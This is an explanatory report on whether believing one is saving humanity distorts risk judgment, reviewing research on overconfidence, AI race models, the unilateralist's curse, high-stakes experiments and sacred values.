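# Does believing you hold billions of lives in your hands distort risk judgment?

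## What would count as distorted risk judgment

People who develop vaccines, design weapons or build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes say their work will save humanity, or a very large part of it, from disaster or suffering. Such a description is a salvation framing. It may be accurate, since vaccines have saved a great many people, but it is unclear how believing it affects a person's judgment of danger. Someone who thinks billions of lives depend on a project might judge its hazards less accurately than other people do, more accurately, or about as well.

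Almost no study has directly tested the effect of believing you hold billions of lives in your hands. Most of the evidence comes from related questions, such as how people's estimates shift when an experimenter raises the number of lives at stake, or how executives with an inflated view of themselves run their companies. Using this evidence requires a standard of sound judgment that works for enormous dangers that have never happened.

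### Calibration and the three kinds of overconfidence

A risk judgment is an estimate of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The usual test of such estimates is calibration, the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain a related idea with a weather forecaster. If one in twenty of her sunny forecasts has been wrong, and the past is a fair guide to the future, her next sunny forecast deserves 95% confidence. If she claims to be 99% sure, she is miscalibrated even if the day turns out sunny.

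The test needs a long record of predictions, and nobody has one for human extinction. A good record on short-run questions does not yet show whose estimate of a catastrophe to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament in which 169 specialists and "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record on earlier questions) made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics, including the risk of human extinction. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers. Participants who did well on those 38 were about as worried about extinction as those who did badly; the correlations were all close to zero.

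A weaker test needs no record at all. The chance that a dam wall fails does not depend on how many people live below it, or on whether the engineer thinks of herself as their protector. If her estimate moves when only those things change, something other than evidence has moved it. (She may of course look harder at the wall once she learns there is a town below, and a second look can change an estimate for good reasons.)

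Overconfidence comes in more than one form. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate three:

- Overestimation is overrating one's own performance. A student thinks she got five of ten quiz questions right and in fact got three.
- Overplacement is overrating one's rank. She thinks hers was the best score in the class, when half the class beat her.
- Overprecision is too much certainty. Asked for a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, people give ranges that are too narrow. Ranges of this kind catch the right answer less than half the time.

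Moore and Healy argue that the three can occur separately, although researchers had routinely assumed they had the same cause. On hard tasks people overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they underestimate their scores but believe they did better. Moore and Healy attribute this to imperfect information rather than vanity. People know too little about their own performance, and even less about everyone else's, so their guesses stay close to what they expected beforehand. Someone who expected five out of ten and got two might guess three for herself and four for the rest of the class. In one experiment they cite, students on average put their chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the indigenous vegetation of the Amazon at 6%.

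Saving humanity is presumably about as hard as a task can be. If the quiz pattern carries over, the typical would-be rescuer should overestimate their chance of success but think other people better able to do it. Something else would have to explain a person's conviction that they alone can be trusted with the job. People in general also overestimate low-probability risks, such as the risk of dying in the coming year, so a would-be rescuer's overestimate of a rare danger would show little about the mission's effect on judgment unless other people overestimated the danger less.

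A sacred value, or protected value, is one that a person refuses to trade for money or other ordinary goods. Moral licensing means behaving less morally after acting morally, or after being seen to do so. Grandiosity is an inflated sense of one's importance, ability or goodness.

### Misjudging a risk and accepting one

Risk taking, which means choosing an option with a chance of harm, is poor evidence about risk judgment on its own because the choice can be reasonable or unreasonable. If an operation kills one patient in five, a surgeon who knows this, tells the patient and operates may have judged the danger accurately. A surgeon who believes it kills one in fifty has misjudged the danger, even if the patient recovers.

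Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, measured how risky people think something is separately from how willing they are to do it. Their questionnaire asked people to rate both for various risky activities, in domains from gambling to health. Differences in risk taking were associated with differences in the dangers and benefits people perceived, and much less with how they felt about the dangers they perceived. If that holds at very high stakes, bold people often see the situation differently from cautious people. But they may see a larger benefit, and people who believe they are saving billions of lives see an enormous benefit almost by definition. Only the part of their boldness that comes from seeing less danger would count as distorted risk judgment.

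How much danger could a clear-sighted person accept? The economist Charles Jones has worked through a case. In Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries some chance of ending humanity. Society should keep going as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g

where g is the extra growth, δ the yearly chance of extinction and v(c) the value of a year of life, counted in years of consumption. For an average American today v(c) is about 6, and it climbs as people get richer. With a yearly risk of 1%, the left side starts at 6% against growth of 10%, so society carries on. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, the right stopping point comes after 40 years. By then people consume 55 times as much, and humanity has run a one-in-three chance of dying out. With a yearly risk of 2% the left side starts at 12%, and society should stop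 at once.

In this model, it can be optimal to accept a one-in-three risk of human extinction even though nobody misjudges anything. The result depends on preferences as much as on facts. If the wellbeing gained from extra consumption diminishes faster, the same 1% yearly risk justifies only four and a half years of use, for a total risk of 4%. SIEPR's *What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise* reports Jones's finding that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4% to 25% or more. Jones calls the yearly risks of 1% and 2% completely made up, so these results are not forecasts, but they show how much a modest misjudgment could increase the danger. A society that mistook a yearly risk of 2% for 1%, and so used the technology for the 40 years that would be optimal at 1%, would face a 55% chance of extinction.

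The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defended accepting an even higher risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch held everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. That threshold depends heavily on how many years success would add. If it added only 20, the threshold would be 33%. The calculation also counts only people who already exist and compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety research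 reduces the danger over time, waiting a few years is often best if the initial risk is high. Many people will find the argument repellent anyway. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationist position he finds in it abhorrent in present circumstances, and a reader can agree with him without disputing any of Bostrom's probabilities.

Rivalry can also produce risk taking without any mistake about the risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had participants race in pairs. Each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but added to their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players chose Unsafe often in every group,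 and no less often at 60% than at 90%. Their separately measured risk preferences did not predict their choices. In unplanned follow-up analyses, players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so, and falling behind also made that choice more likely. The rules set the risk, so players could take it without underestimating it. However, only their own winnings were at stake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) extends the idea to governments, warning that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

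### A builder decides whether to join a race

Suppose a builder is deciding whether to develop a dangerous technology that a rival will develop anyway. AI companies often say they are in this situation. The builder thinks there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone if the rival builds alone. The builder's own team would be more careful, and by joining could lower the chance to 15%. With 8 billion people alive, that reduction would save 400 million lives in expectation.

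Now suppose that joining also speeds up the race. Everyone has less time for testing, and that adds six points.

| Choice | Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain, rival builds | 20% | 1.6 billion |
| Join, no effect on the race | 15% | 1.2 billion |
| Join and speed up the race | 21% | 1.68 billion |

Joining now costs 80 million expected lives. The general form is short:

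expected lives saved = N × (risk if the builder abstains − risk if the builder joins)

N, the number of people at stake, affects how much good or harm joining does, but not which of the two it does. Joining helps if the bracket is positive and harms if it is negative, whether N is 800 or 8 billion. Population size also drops out of the decision in Jones's model, because each person shares in both the growth and the danger.

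The number of lives does matter when the builder would have to give up something other than lives to join. Saving an expected 400 million lives will justify losing a fortune or a reputation, but saving four may not. This comparison is useful only to a builder who already knows that joining reduces the danger.

In some races, the size of the disaster matters even less. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a contest in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe strikes all the players, whoever causes it. The loss from a catastrophe is part of the payoff both from moving first and from waiting, so it cancels out, and players deploy early however large the disaster would be. This result depends on the race already being under way. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players choose before the race begins and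 a large enough shared loss can make mutual restraint stable.

The six points in the example are invented, but some theory supports the mechanism behind them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams gain speed by cutting corners on safety. When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, μ measures how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting, and e is enmity, which equals 1 when a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ and e are both 1, two teams produce a disaster half the time, and three teams do so two thirds of the time. But if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win. *Against racing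 to AGI* (2025) adds that a faster race leaves less time for safety research at every level of capability.

Joining may still be the right choice. A builder who thinks the speeding-up effect has an even chance of happening would expect joining to lower the risk by two points on balance, and should join. On these numbers, abstaining is better only if the effect is more than 83% likely. If the effect added twelve points of risk instead of six, that threshold would fall to 42%, so the answer depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

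The difference between the two risks is also sensitive to small errors. If the 20% and the 15% are each independently uncertain by five points (one standard deviation), there is about a 24% chance that joining raises the danger, even if it does nothing to the race. The outcome won't settle whether joining raised or lowered the danger. The builder either joins or abstains, so only one of the two risks ever applies, and it produces a single yes-or-no result.

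The 15% is also largely the builder's estimate of its own conduct. It rests on the claim that this team would be more careful than the rival, would stay careful under pressure and would stop if it had to. Overplacement would bias this estimate in the builder's favor, and multiplying by 8 billion would make the error look like lives saved. Refusing to use numbers would not solve the problem. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to draw on, and argues that where doing nothing is itself a choice, people have to work with rough and contested probabilities. That seems right, but a figure calculated from a rough probability should be presented as rough too.

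### The unilateralist's curse

A group of unbiased people can still produce a bad decision if any one of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon everybody knows.

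Their model puts numbers on this. Let a project have a true value of −1, where anything below zero does harm. Each actor sees the true value plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and goes ahead if the result looks positive. A single actor goes wrong when the error is larger than +1, which happens 16% of the time. For N independent actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

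1 − F(1)^N

where F(1), about 0.84, is the chance that an error stays below +1. With five actors the answer is 58%. With ten it is 82%. Every actor in the model wants only the common good, and their errors average out to zero.

In the model, the actors who go ahead believe, on average, that the project is worth about +0.5, when its true value is −1. A historian who studied only these actors would find that they badly overrated the project, and might well blame their sense of mission. But selection alone would produce the same overestimate even if nobody's judgment were distorted. So a case in which someone went ahead while their peers held back does not by itself show that the mission distorted their judgment.

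Actors who know about the curse can protect themselves by launching a project only if they estimate its value to be above some threshold greater than zero. If projects' true values are spread symmetrically around zero, Bostrom and colleagues find that the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. A threshold of 1 lowers the chance that at least one of four actors launches the same bad project from about 50% to about 9%.

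*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an actor's choice matters only if everyone else has held back, and that their restraint is evidence that the project is bad. With 15 actors whose private impressions are each right 75% of the time, a harmful project goes ahead 99% of the time if they all follow their own impressions. If they allow for what the others' restraint implies, an actor with a favourable impression should act only about 15% of the time, and the harmful project goes ahead in about 43% of cases. A majority vote would get it wrong in under 2%. The curse is therefore strongest when people trust their own impressions and ignore what others have concluded. A salvation framing might encourage this, since people who think themselves uniquely placed to help have a ready reason to discount everyone else's caution, but at this stage that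 is a guess.

The curse also applies when any one person can block a good project, because the most pessimistic estimate then decides the outcome. Someone who expects to save humanity by stopping projects is therefore as exposed to the curse as someone who expects to do so by building them. Still, acting alone doesn't prove bad judgment. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour conformity. Many advances came from people whose contemporaries disapproved, and Daniel Ellsberg presumably would have lost a vote among the officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers.

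### When the safety argument may itself be wrong

Suppose a review puts the chance of a catastrophe at 3 in a million, a figure that also turns up in accounts of the wartime fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. How worried should a reader of the review be? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the reviewers have estimated something narrower than the chance of catastrophe. They have estimated the chance of catastrophe if their own argument is sound. The full chance is

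P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

where X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound and ¬A means that it is not. Give the argument a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and suppose that the catastrophe has a 1% chance if the flaw is there. The flawed case adds 10 in a million, and the total comes to about 13 in a million. Roughly three quarters of the danger now comes from the possibility that somebody made a mistake.

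A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite hospital studies that imply dose errors in 1 to 2% of cases. A risk analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator, needed around 30 steps, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of being wrong. The collider ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety case. The case relied on the Earth's long survival under natural cosmic rays, but people could only observe this on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate of the risk was still less than one in a trillion per year, and as far as anyone can tell, the collider was not dangerous.

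The weakest part of the formula is the 1%, the assumed chance of disaster if a safety argument fails. Nobody has good evidence for that figure, and if the right one were one in a million, the correction would almost vanish. The correction also matters little when the first estimate is moderate, since a small chance of error hardly changes a 15% risk. It matters when someone claims near certainty in either direction. A person who is 99.9% sure of doom should lower their estimate of the risk a little, for the same reason that a person who is 99.9999% sure of safety should raise theirs. Barrett and colleagues faced a practical version of this problem in a small part of an argument that an AI system could not help with cyberattacks. The part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in that part, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component. With 95% confidence in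 each, treating them as independent, confidence in that part would fall to about 70%.

One might reply that no argument is perfect, so anyone who can imagine a big enough disaster could forbid anything. Philosophers call a related worry Pascal's mugging, in which people are pressured to act on a negligible probability because the claimed stakes are huge. Ord and colleagues answer that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of ending the world, and keeping hold of it seems just as likely to do so, so the two fears cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies differently for AI, where the probabilities people claim are far from tiny.

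High stakes justify more checking. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths amounts to a thousand expected deaths and deserves more study, while the same extra chance of a house fire does not. But high stakes are not evidence about what the checking will find, and caring about the result doesn't guarantee a fair check. An advocate who wants a project to be safe and a protester who wants it to be dangerous are both liable to build their wishes into their models. Ord and colleagues recommend independent replication and a second team tasked with demonstrating a risk.

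### What the evidence has to decide between

A salvation framing may make no difference, in which case people who hold one judge danger about as well or as badly as comparable people who do not. There are four other main predictions, and more than one could be true. In the race example, a builder who overestimates the danger from the rival raises the 20% figure, and one who overestimates their own team's care lowers the 15% figure. Both errors make joining look better, so evidence that someone exaggerates a threat is not evidence that they will act cautiously.

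- Danger underrated: people who need a project to go ahead come to think it safe. They would put the risks of their own work lower than equally informed people with no such mission do, and lower than the accident record, where one exists.
- Danger overrated: people whose purpose is to avert a disaster come to see it as likelier or closer than it is. They would raise more false alarms and credit rivals with more progress or worse intentions than later evidence supports.
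- One's own reliability overrated: people judge the hazard itself about right and misjudge their own skill, care or willingness to stop. They would expect fewer errors from themselves than independent reviewers find, and would place themselves above peers who do just as well.
- More care taken: people who believe that billions of lives depend on them check harder, invite critics and ask for stronger evidence before acting. Their estimates would be better calibrated than those of comparable people with less at stake, and they would delay or abandon more projects that turn out to be unsafe.

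## Experiments that raise the stakes or the number of lives

Experimenters can't make a volunteer responsible for billions of real lives, so they either pay people a lot of money for good answers or ask them to imagine that more lives are in danger. Money is a poor substitute for human survival, but the payment is real and the experimenter knows the right answers, so the payment studies are a reasonable place to start.

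### A month's income for the right answer

A large enough bonus should remove common errors of judgment if high stakes make people more careful and care makes them more accurate. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Every student first answered two questions for a flat fee, then two questions of a different kind for a bonus of either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings (about $130). The larger bonus was more than the median student earned in a month. Only the size of the bonus was randomized, so the fair comparison is between small and large bonuses, not between a bonus and none.

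One of the tasks was a risk judgment in the strict sense. Suppose 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. A mammogram picks up 80% of the cancers, but it also comes back positive for 9.6% of the women who are healthy. How likely is it that a woman with a positive result has cancer? The answer is

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8%

Most people guess far too high because they neglect how rare the disease is. Only about 11% of the students' answers to problems in this form came within five percentage points of the right one. The success rate was about three points lower with the large bonus than with the small one, a difference that could easily be chance, and Enke and colleagues could rule out a gain of more than four points. When they restated the problem in counts of women and added a diagram, 25% of answers were right with the small bonus and about 33% with the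 large one, but that difference could also be chance.

The students tried harder when a month's income was at stake, spending about 40% longer on each question. But an irrelevant number, based on the last digit of their phone number, skewed their estimates of unrelated quantities as much as it did when only a dollar was at stake. They clearly improved only on trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, where the share of correct answers rose from 38% to 48%. For example, suppose a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5.

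Enke and colleagues suggest that effort helps people resist a tempting answer but cannot give them a method they lack. The timing data fit this, since an extra minute on a problem was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of solving it. A group of 68 economists and students of experimental economics had expected the bonuses to help much more than they did, predicting that performance would improve by a quarter with the small bonus and by another quarter with the large one.

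Estimating the chance of a catastrophe looks more like the mammogram problem than the bat-and-ball problem, because it involves a rare event and an inference that most people have never learned to make. Someone with a sense of mission might therefore think about a danger for longer and still make the same mistake. But the students worked alone for about an hour and couldn't ask a statistician, whereas a well-funded project can. The experiment shows that wanting to be right isn't enough, but it doesn't show how much a motivated organization could gain by paying for better methods.

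Very large rewards can also make people worse at a task. In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues had 87 residents of a rural Indian town play six games of memory, dexterity and puzzle solving. The top prize in each game was 4, 40 or 400 rupees, depending on the player's group, and 400 rupees was close to a month's average spending in rural India. Players in the low and middle groups won 35% and 37% of the money available to them, while those in the high group won 20%. In one puzzle, fitting nine metal pieces into a frame, nobody playing for 400 rupees reached the top level, compared with between a quarter and a third of the other players. Only three of the six games gave a clear result on their own.

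Ariely and colleagues then offered 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology up to $300 for four minutes' work. The students got worse at finding pairs of numbers that add up to ten, but faster at pressing two keys in turn. In a third experiment, the pay stayed the same but the social pressure varied. Students in Chicago solved an average of 1.16 out of three anagrams in private and 0.67 when they stood up and worked in front of the group.

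Large rewards did harm in India but not in Nairobi, plausibly because the Indian players had a time limit or a fixed number of tries, while the Nairobi students could take as long as they needed. If so, choking under pressure is more of a hazard for a pilot landing a damaged aircraft than for someone writing a risk assessment. None of Ariely's games involved judging a danger.

### Confidence when being right matters

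Playing for a month's income hardly changed how confident the Nairobi students were in their answers. This is evidence that high stakes don't directly cause overconfidence, but it isn't strong evidence, because the students rated their confidence only at the end. The average ratings were also already high, between 4.6 and 6.2 on a scale that went up to 7.

Blanton, Pelham and colleagues (2001), in *Overconfidence as Dissonance Reduction*, proposed a less direct route to overconfidence. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash, such as thinking yourself knowledgeable while suspecting that you are wrong. Feeling certain is one way to get rid of that discomfort. If so, people should be most overconfident when being wrong would threaten their self-image.

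In their first study, they asked 141 students how much they liked Coke and Pepsi, then had them taste both from unlabeled cups and say which was which. Students with a strong preference were no better at telling the two apart, but they were more confident in their answers. Before the tasting, some students had written about a part of their lives that made them proud, while the others had listed American states. Among those who listed states, each extra point of preference (on a scale from 0 to 8) went with about three percentage points more confidence, but preference made no difference to confidence in the other group.

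In the second study, 194 students rated on the last page of a psychology exam how important it was to do well in the course, and then how likely they were to have answered each of four exam questions correctly. Just before the fourth rating, some of them read a reminder that they could drop their lowest exam score. Only 36% of the class got this fourth question right. Without the reminder, students who called doing well extremely important put their chances at 75% on average, and the others at 60%, after an adjustment for who was actually right. With the reminder, the two groups averaged 65% and 64%.

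Blanton and colleagues assigned the writing exercise and the reminder but only measured importance, so students who cared more may have been more confident for some unrelated reason. The effect of the reminder is hard to explain that way, since a grading rule doesn't change what anyone knows about psychology. But the key result in each study only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, so I wouldn't rely much on either alone.

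A person who believes that billions of lives depend on their judgment cannot discard a bad result the way a student can drop their lowest score. If the dissonance account is right, their overconfidence would come from what an error would imply about them, and the number of lives would matter only by changing that implication. This would also explain why the bonus in Nairobi had no such effect, since a student can lose a bonus on a card puzzle without thinking less of herself.

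Confidence can also grow while people are still making up their minds. Once people lean toward an option, they tend to read new evidence as more favorable to it than it is, which psychologists call information distortion. Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025) tested for this in *When deciding creates overconfidence* by asking American and Korean entrepreneurs to consider a hypothetical business selling either a laundry additive or a furniture coating. The entrepreneurs read an introduction and then four pieces of information, which the researchers had written and pretested to favor neither accepting nor rejecting the venture. Average confidence rose from 31 to 53 on a 100-point scale, although unbiased readers should have finished about as confident as they began.

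The surer the entrepreneurs already were, the more they distorted what they read, and those who distorted more also gained more confidence. They were unaware of this, since their ratings of their own bias were unrelated to how biased they were. People who rejected the venture showed the same cycle as people who accepted it, so the distortion reinforces a person's initial leaning rather than boldness in particular.

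Boyle and colleagues gave everyone neutral evidence and did not vary the stakes, so their study can't show whether a grand purpose makes the distortion worse. They also excluded 31 of the 99 entrepreneurs, some for never leaning either way and some for finding the venture unrealistic. Twelve of the 99 were completely certain after reading only the introduction, which left no room for their confidence to rise. A salvation framing could plausibly also give people a strong leaning before they see any evidence about the particular project.

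In earlier experiments that Boyle and colleagues review, people distorted evidence less when they saw it all at once, or when they rated each piece before they knew what decision it bore on. In groups of four business students, distortion stayed negligible as long as each option had at least one advocate.

### From six lives to six billion

The best-known experiment on gambling with lives is the disease problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Participants chose between two plans for fighting a fatal disease that threatens 600 people. The first saves 200 people for certain. The second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% of people chose the certain plan. A second group read the same plans described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people die for certain. Under the second, there is a one-third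 chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. In this group, 78% chose the gamble.

Both plans leave 200 people alive on average, so a person can reasonably choose either. Switching plans because the wording changed is harder to defend. Psychologists call this a framing effect, but this report calls it a "wording effect" to avoid confusion with a salvation framing.

Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Social cues and verbal framing in risky choice*, came closest to the situation of someone who believes billions of lives depend on them. They compared a group of six people in danger with a group of 6 billion, roughly everyone alive at the time. Shimizu and Udagawa (2011), in *A re-examination of the effect of contextual group size*, reprint those results and add two large samples of the Japanese public, one interviewed face to face and one surveyed online.

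| Sample | People in danger | Chose the gamble, options worded as lives saved | Chose the gamble, options worded as deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 6 billion | 36% | 66% |
| Wang and colleagues | 6 | 70% | 70% |
| Japan, interviews | 600 | 31% | 46% |
| Japan, interviews | 60 | 33% | 58% |
| Japan, interviews | 6 | 43% | 54% |
| Japan, web | 60,000 | 26% | 43% |
| Japan, web | 600 | 30% | 47% |
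| Japan, web | 6 | 44% | 64% |

The wording of the question changed the choices of Wang's participants by 30 percentage points when the world was at stake, but made no difference when six lives were. Wang's explanation is that a group of six brings family to mind, which gives people firm feelings to guide their choice, whereas six billion people are an abstraction, so people rely on the wording instead.

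However, each of Wang's percentages comes from only 50 people. The 95% confidence interval for the 30-point gap runs from 11 to 49 points, and the interval for the zero gap runs from 18 points in one direction to 18 in the other. The wording effect was probably larger for 6 billion people than for six, but the data barely support that conclusion.

The Japanese results don't show the same contrast between small and large groups. The wording made a difference at every group size, although for six people in the interviews the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .059), and the effect was not reliably weaker in small groups. Participants again gambled less overall as the group grew. Each tenfold increase in the number of people cut the odds of choosing the gamble by roughly a fifth.

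The decline may well stop at some point. In the web survey, people gambled about as often for 60,000 lives as for 6,000. Wang's results for 6 billion lives also look much like those from his earlier experiment with 600, in which 40% chose the gamble under the "saved" wording and 68% under the "deaths" wording, though the two experiments used different participants. If people respond to 6 billion lives much as they do to 600, believing that billions are at stake may affect their decisions less than one would expect from the size of the number.

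In *How can group experience influence the cue priority?*, Shimizu and Udagawa (2011) used the same web survey to study a different question. They report that the wording effect disappears when the group in the problem is the same size as one the person knows from their own life, such as a family they are responsible for. Because the respondents were the same, the analysis is not independent confirmation. Nobody has experience of a group of 8 billion, so on this account people deciding the fate of humanity should be especially susceptible to the wording.

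Higher stakes make people gamble less with money, but they don't explain why people gamble less for large groups. *Comparing Incommensurable Quantities*, a 2026 paper with Chinese participants, replicated an older finding about money. In the replication, 41% took the riskier option when the sums were small and 25% when they were large. Shimizu and Udagawa (2018), in *Is human life worth peanuts?*, gave 1,049 people a version in which the six patients were strangers, friends or the respondent's own family. Under the "saved" wording, 28% gambled for 600 strangers, 37% for six strangers and 42% for six relatives. People presumably value their relatives more than strangers, yet they gambled more for them.

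Shimizu and Udagawa suggest that fairness explains this. The certain plan saves two members of the family and lets four die, while the gamble gives all six the same chance. Someone who refuses to choose between their children may prefer the gamble without misjudging probabilities or liking risk. Perhaps a person who thinks of all humanity as family would feel the same way, but no one has tested that.

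### "Everyone dies unless we act"

A warning that everyone will die unless we act combines the largest possible group with a description in terms of deaths. Results from the disease problem suggest that the mention of death should push people toward a gamble, but the size of the group should not. Describing the outcomes as deaths raised the share of people choosing the gamble by 30 percentage points in Wang's 6-billion version and by 14 to 18 points in the Japanese samples for groups of 600 or more. Even with that wording, most of the Japanese respondents chose the certain plan.

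Unlike the disease problem, the warning offers no certain plan. If inaction really does kill everyone, any gamble with some chance of survival is better, and choosing it is no sign of bias. The weak point is that premise. In the earlier example of a builder deciding whether to join a race, the chance of catastrophe if the builder abstained was 20%. A builder who says that everyone will die otherwise has raised that chance to 100%, which makes even a project with a 90% chance of killing everyone look worth trying.

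The disease problem can't show whether people make that mistake, because the experimenter tells them the odds, so it measures only how much risk they take. The choices were also imaginary, and nobody told the participants that they were the only ones who could help. In the Japanese interviews, 31% of people gave no answer or said they didn't know. A better experiment would give people ambiguous evidence about a hazard, tell some of them that the hazard threatened six people and others that it threatened everyone, and ask both groups how likely the disaster was.

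### Deciding on other people's behalf

A would-be savior also takes risks for people who haven't agreed to them. On average, any difference between the risks people take for themselves and for others is very small. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, pooled 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference. Polman and Wu (2020), in *Decision making for others involving risk*, also reviewed a divided literature, in which people chose more boldly for others in some experiments, more cautiously in some and no differently in the rest.

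Batteux and colleagues found that people were more cautious for others in medical choices and bolder for others in choices about personal relationships, a difference the averages hide. In choices about money, people deciding for themselves took less risk when the options were worded as gains and more when they were worded as losses. Both tendencies were weaker when they decided for someone else. The extra caution in medical choices appeared when the options were worded as losses. Responsibility for others may therefore partly offset the effect of describing options in terms of deaths, but participants in the disease problem were already deciding for others and the wording still affected their choices.

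Closeness might matter as well. *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a meta-analysis that found more caution when the chooser and the recipient had a reciprocal relationship, and no clear difference when they did not. The first result rests on six studies, and the difference between the two kinds of relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). The meta-analysis attributes the caution to a wish to avoid blame for losses. That motive would be weak in someone who expects either to save the world or to fail and leave no survivors who could blame them.

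People can also show caution by avoiding a decision. In *Computational and neurobiological foundations of leadership decisions* (Edelson et al., 2018), volunteers could either make a risky choice themselves or leave it to their group. On average, they were more reluctant to decide when the outcome affected the whole group than when it affected only them. Their attitude to risk stayed much the same, but they wanted to be more certain of the best choice before making it for others.

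This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that responsibility makes people hold their own judgment to a higher standard. The effect varied from person to person, and people who showed less of it scored higher on measures of leadership. If the same holds outside the laboratory, the people who volunteer to decide for humanity will tend to be those least slowed by responsibility.

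## Experiments on sacred values and moral conviction

Someone who has built a career around saving humanity was committed to that goal long before any particular decision, unlike a volunteer choosing between two plans for 600 imaginary patients. Psychologists study such commitments as sacred values. They have also tested whether approving or disapproving of something changes how dangerous people think it is.

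### Measuring a refusal to trade

Researchers usually detect a sacred value with one question. They name an action, such as causing the extinction of a fish species, and ask whether a person has no objection to it, would accept it if the benefits were great enough, or would reject it however great the benefits. They count anyone who gives the last answer as having a sacred, or protected, value for fish species.

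In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) found across five studies that people with a protected value tended to get angry at the thought of trading it for something else and to consider a small violation as bad as a large one. They cared about their own part in the harm as well as the result. They also tended to deny, through wishful thinking, that any trade was necessary. In 1996 Lim and Baron found the same pattern among students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States.

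The wishful denial of trade-offs matters most for risk judgment. A builder who can't bear to weigh rescuing humanity against endangering it can avoid doing so by believing that the project endangers nobody. But this is a conjecture, because Baron and Spranca measured attitudes to trade-offs, not estimates of danger.

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) asked student political activists about ordinary purchases, such as a house or a doctor's services, and about deals that American law forbids or restricts, such as buying votes, body organs or the right to adopt a child. They combined anger, harsh judgments of anyone who would allow the deal and a wish to punish into one outrage score, which averaged 4.48 for the taboo deals and 2.68 for the ordinary ones. But the taboo deals hardly bothered libertarians.

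In a second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director. In one version, he could spend a million dollars on a five-year-old boy's liver transplant or on equipment and salaries. Outrage averaged 1.51 on a seven-point scale when he chose the boy at once and 3.43 when he did so after long thought. In the other version, he had one liver for two dying boys, and long thought reduced outrage, which averaged 4.37 when he decided quickly and 3.18 when he took his time.

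In an organization whose staff treat its mission as sacred, a colleague who spends weeks weighing the mission against money may therefore look disloyal, even if she ends up backing the mission. But a project that might save billions of people and might also kill them resembles the case of the two boys, in which people respected deliberation. The reaction would depend largely on whether the staff see the project's hazards as a threat to lives or as a commercial and legal nuisance. If only the benefits seem to involve lives, stopping to weigh the hazards could look like a betrayal.

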